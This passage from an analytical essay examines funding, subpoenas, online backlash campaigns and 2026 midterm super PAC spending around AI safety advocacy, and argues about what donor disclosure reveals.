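One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53. Goldman (2025) recounts in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the subpoena. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was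 working with a commercial competitor.

OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary told reporters that the company wanted to know whether the groups' funders held equity in its competitors. That was a fair question. Futurism names Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic and paid for AI safety work, among the people OpenAI had in mind.

But OpenAI asked for more than the names of donors. It wanted all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. It also asked the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, for its documents about OpenAI's governance and investors. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Such a list would be useful to a company that wanted to know who was talking to its critics,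 but it would not reveal who funds the group.

OpenAI produced little evidence for its suspicion. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk, and Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said in October that he had heard nothing since. OpenAI suspected that another group, CANI, was linked to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. According to The Decoder, the elderly couple who owned the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

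The groups' supporters read too much into these denials. Encode could be telling the truth about Musk and still have other donors the public would like to know about. A company has much less excuse to subpoena a group that publishes a full list of its donors.

### The backlash of September 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, critics began to describe the whole field as a paid network. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), one of the more detailed versions, argues that AI companies commission safety tests, safety organisations publicise the alarming results, philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power. It calls the testers "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compares them with the people who once tried to police disinformation on social media, whom it regards as censors.

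Its main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested alternatives to simply restoring or banning Donald Trump's Facebook account, such as a seven-day delay on posts or a quiz for people who wanted to read content that broke the rules. Two years later OpenAI appointed him to a committee advising on grants for experiments in letting the public help set AI rules. One man's move between two fields does not show that AI safety groups want to control political speech, and it is even weaker evidence that anybody paid them to. None of the four dangers in Dario Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing concerns speech. A critic who sees censorship in such a proposal would need to point to a definition of danger loose enough to cover opinions.

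The foundation also notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. In September 2026 the president was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so federal money was an unlikely reason for RAND to spread them. The report makes a stronger point about investors in AI companies who also support the organisations that assess those companies. That is a real conflict of interest, though it would more likely tempt a tester to reassure the public than to frighten it.

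Other critics did not base their case on funding. Matthew Petti, who treated the advocates as sincere, argued in Reason that AI developers and the people who warn about them share an almost religious belief in superintelligence, which leads them to favour dangerous monopolies.

Johnston, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, tried to find out who was spreading the accusations. Using AI tools and keyword searches, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time but became much more common after Coxon resigned.

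Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen's venture capital firm, or political groups such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a concerted messaging campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. He conceded that many safety groups are well funded.

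His method can show that people with ties to the industry took part, but not how much of the backlash they produced. A search for the phrase "doomer cult" finds people who use it and misses more polite critics. Looking only at the most active accounts can also exaggerate the industry's share. Suppose 60 industry accounts post 50 times each and 940 unconnected people post five times each. The industry accounts then write 3,000 of the 7,700 posts, or 39%, but an analyst who looks only at accounts with more than 20 posts will find only industry accounts. AI tools may also have misclassified some posts, and a reader would need a hand-checked sample to estimate how many.

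A tie to the industry also doesn't prove that someone was paid. One group on Johnston's list, Alliance for the Future, does not disclose its donors, and he describes some commentators' links as uncertain. A sudden rise in posts after big news doesn't prove coordination either. Johnston himself runs a group that criticises AI companies, so his choice of categories deserves scrutiny too.

Particular payments are better evidence of concealment on the industry's side. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Johnston caught Build American AI, a group backed by Leading the Future, paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear industry critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had dismissed the vendor. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on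 opposite sides of the AI debate. People arguing with those accounts could not have known who was behind them, whereas viewers of a video sponsored by ControlAI can at least look up the sponsor.

### Election money in 2026

The largest sums on either side went into American elections. Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked the New York legislator Alex Bores, started in August 2025 and favours light federal rules that override state laws. Public First started months later to oppose it. Two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, founded its parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, including money from donors to both networks.

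| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by its own account | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, which the network may not spend on elections |
| Group for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
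| Group for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The totals come from two 2026 Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The information on donors comes from Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). The totals leave out smaller groups such as Innovation Council Action.

In February, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was giving $20 million to a group that backs candidates. Transformer later revealed, in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, that the company had barred the group from using the gift in federal elections. In July, Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said that neither gift could go towards electing any candidate. Amodei's personal gift of $1 million has no such limit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated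 $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

The restriction achieves less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on election advertisements. A restricted gift of $20 million can pay for all the education, which frees the full $40 million for advertisements. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC in one quarter. Anthropic's gift could have made that transfer easier even if none of the money transferred was Anthropic's.

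Voters also can't fully trace either network's money. When Public First Action announced its $80 million, $20 million had come from Anthropic and about $60 million from other donors, whom nonprofits of this type generally don't have to name. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by the Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

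The side that raised less seems to have spent more on candidates. Gage's figures, which run to 6 November, show $27.9 million in reported spending by pro-industry super PACs and $44.4 million by their opponents. But the larger figure includes groups backed by teachers' unions, tech workers and Democratic donors, whose main complaint is about who controls AI, so it can't all be counted as money from people who fear extinction. Filings also cover only part of what the networks do. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, and even adding that to the reported spending leaves a total well short of the $140 million it said it had raised.

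Both networks also ran ads about issues other than AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another from the same network promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The network's funders presumably didn't care about either candidate's stance on MAGA. This is plain opportunism by the side that accuses safety advocates of saying whatever works.

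The money bought less than its donors hoped. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores alone, and Bores lost his primary. In November, however, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a candidate's party probably mattered more than the advertisements. Public First's support for candidates of both parties also fits poorly with the claim that safety advocates are a partisan front.

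### What a donor's name can tell a listener

Donors often fund views they already hold. Andreessen argued against AI regulation in 2023, two years before Leading the Future existed, and Moskovitz's foundation was paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic did. This history doesn't show that either donor is right, but it doesn't suggest that either invented his view to make money. The people they fund may be equally sincere. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should be judged by what it can do in a laboratory test, regardless of who pays for the test.

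Recipients sometimes act against a funder's interests, which is useful evidence of independence. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, when Moskovitz had money in Anthropic. Yet the center organised November's declaration that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, weeks after the company filed to go public. It would have been unlikely to do so if its opinions were for sale to Anthropic's investors.

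Disclosure also helps listeners judge how many independent sources they have heard from. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had funded RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which received $97 million in two grants. It had also helped to pay for the Horizon fellows, some of whom worked at these think tanks. A senator who heard the same advice from all of them had heard from fewer independent sources than it seemed, even if each adviser was honest. The senator could take this into account only if the funding was disclosed with the advice, rather than reported a year later.
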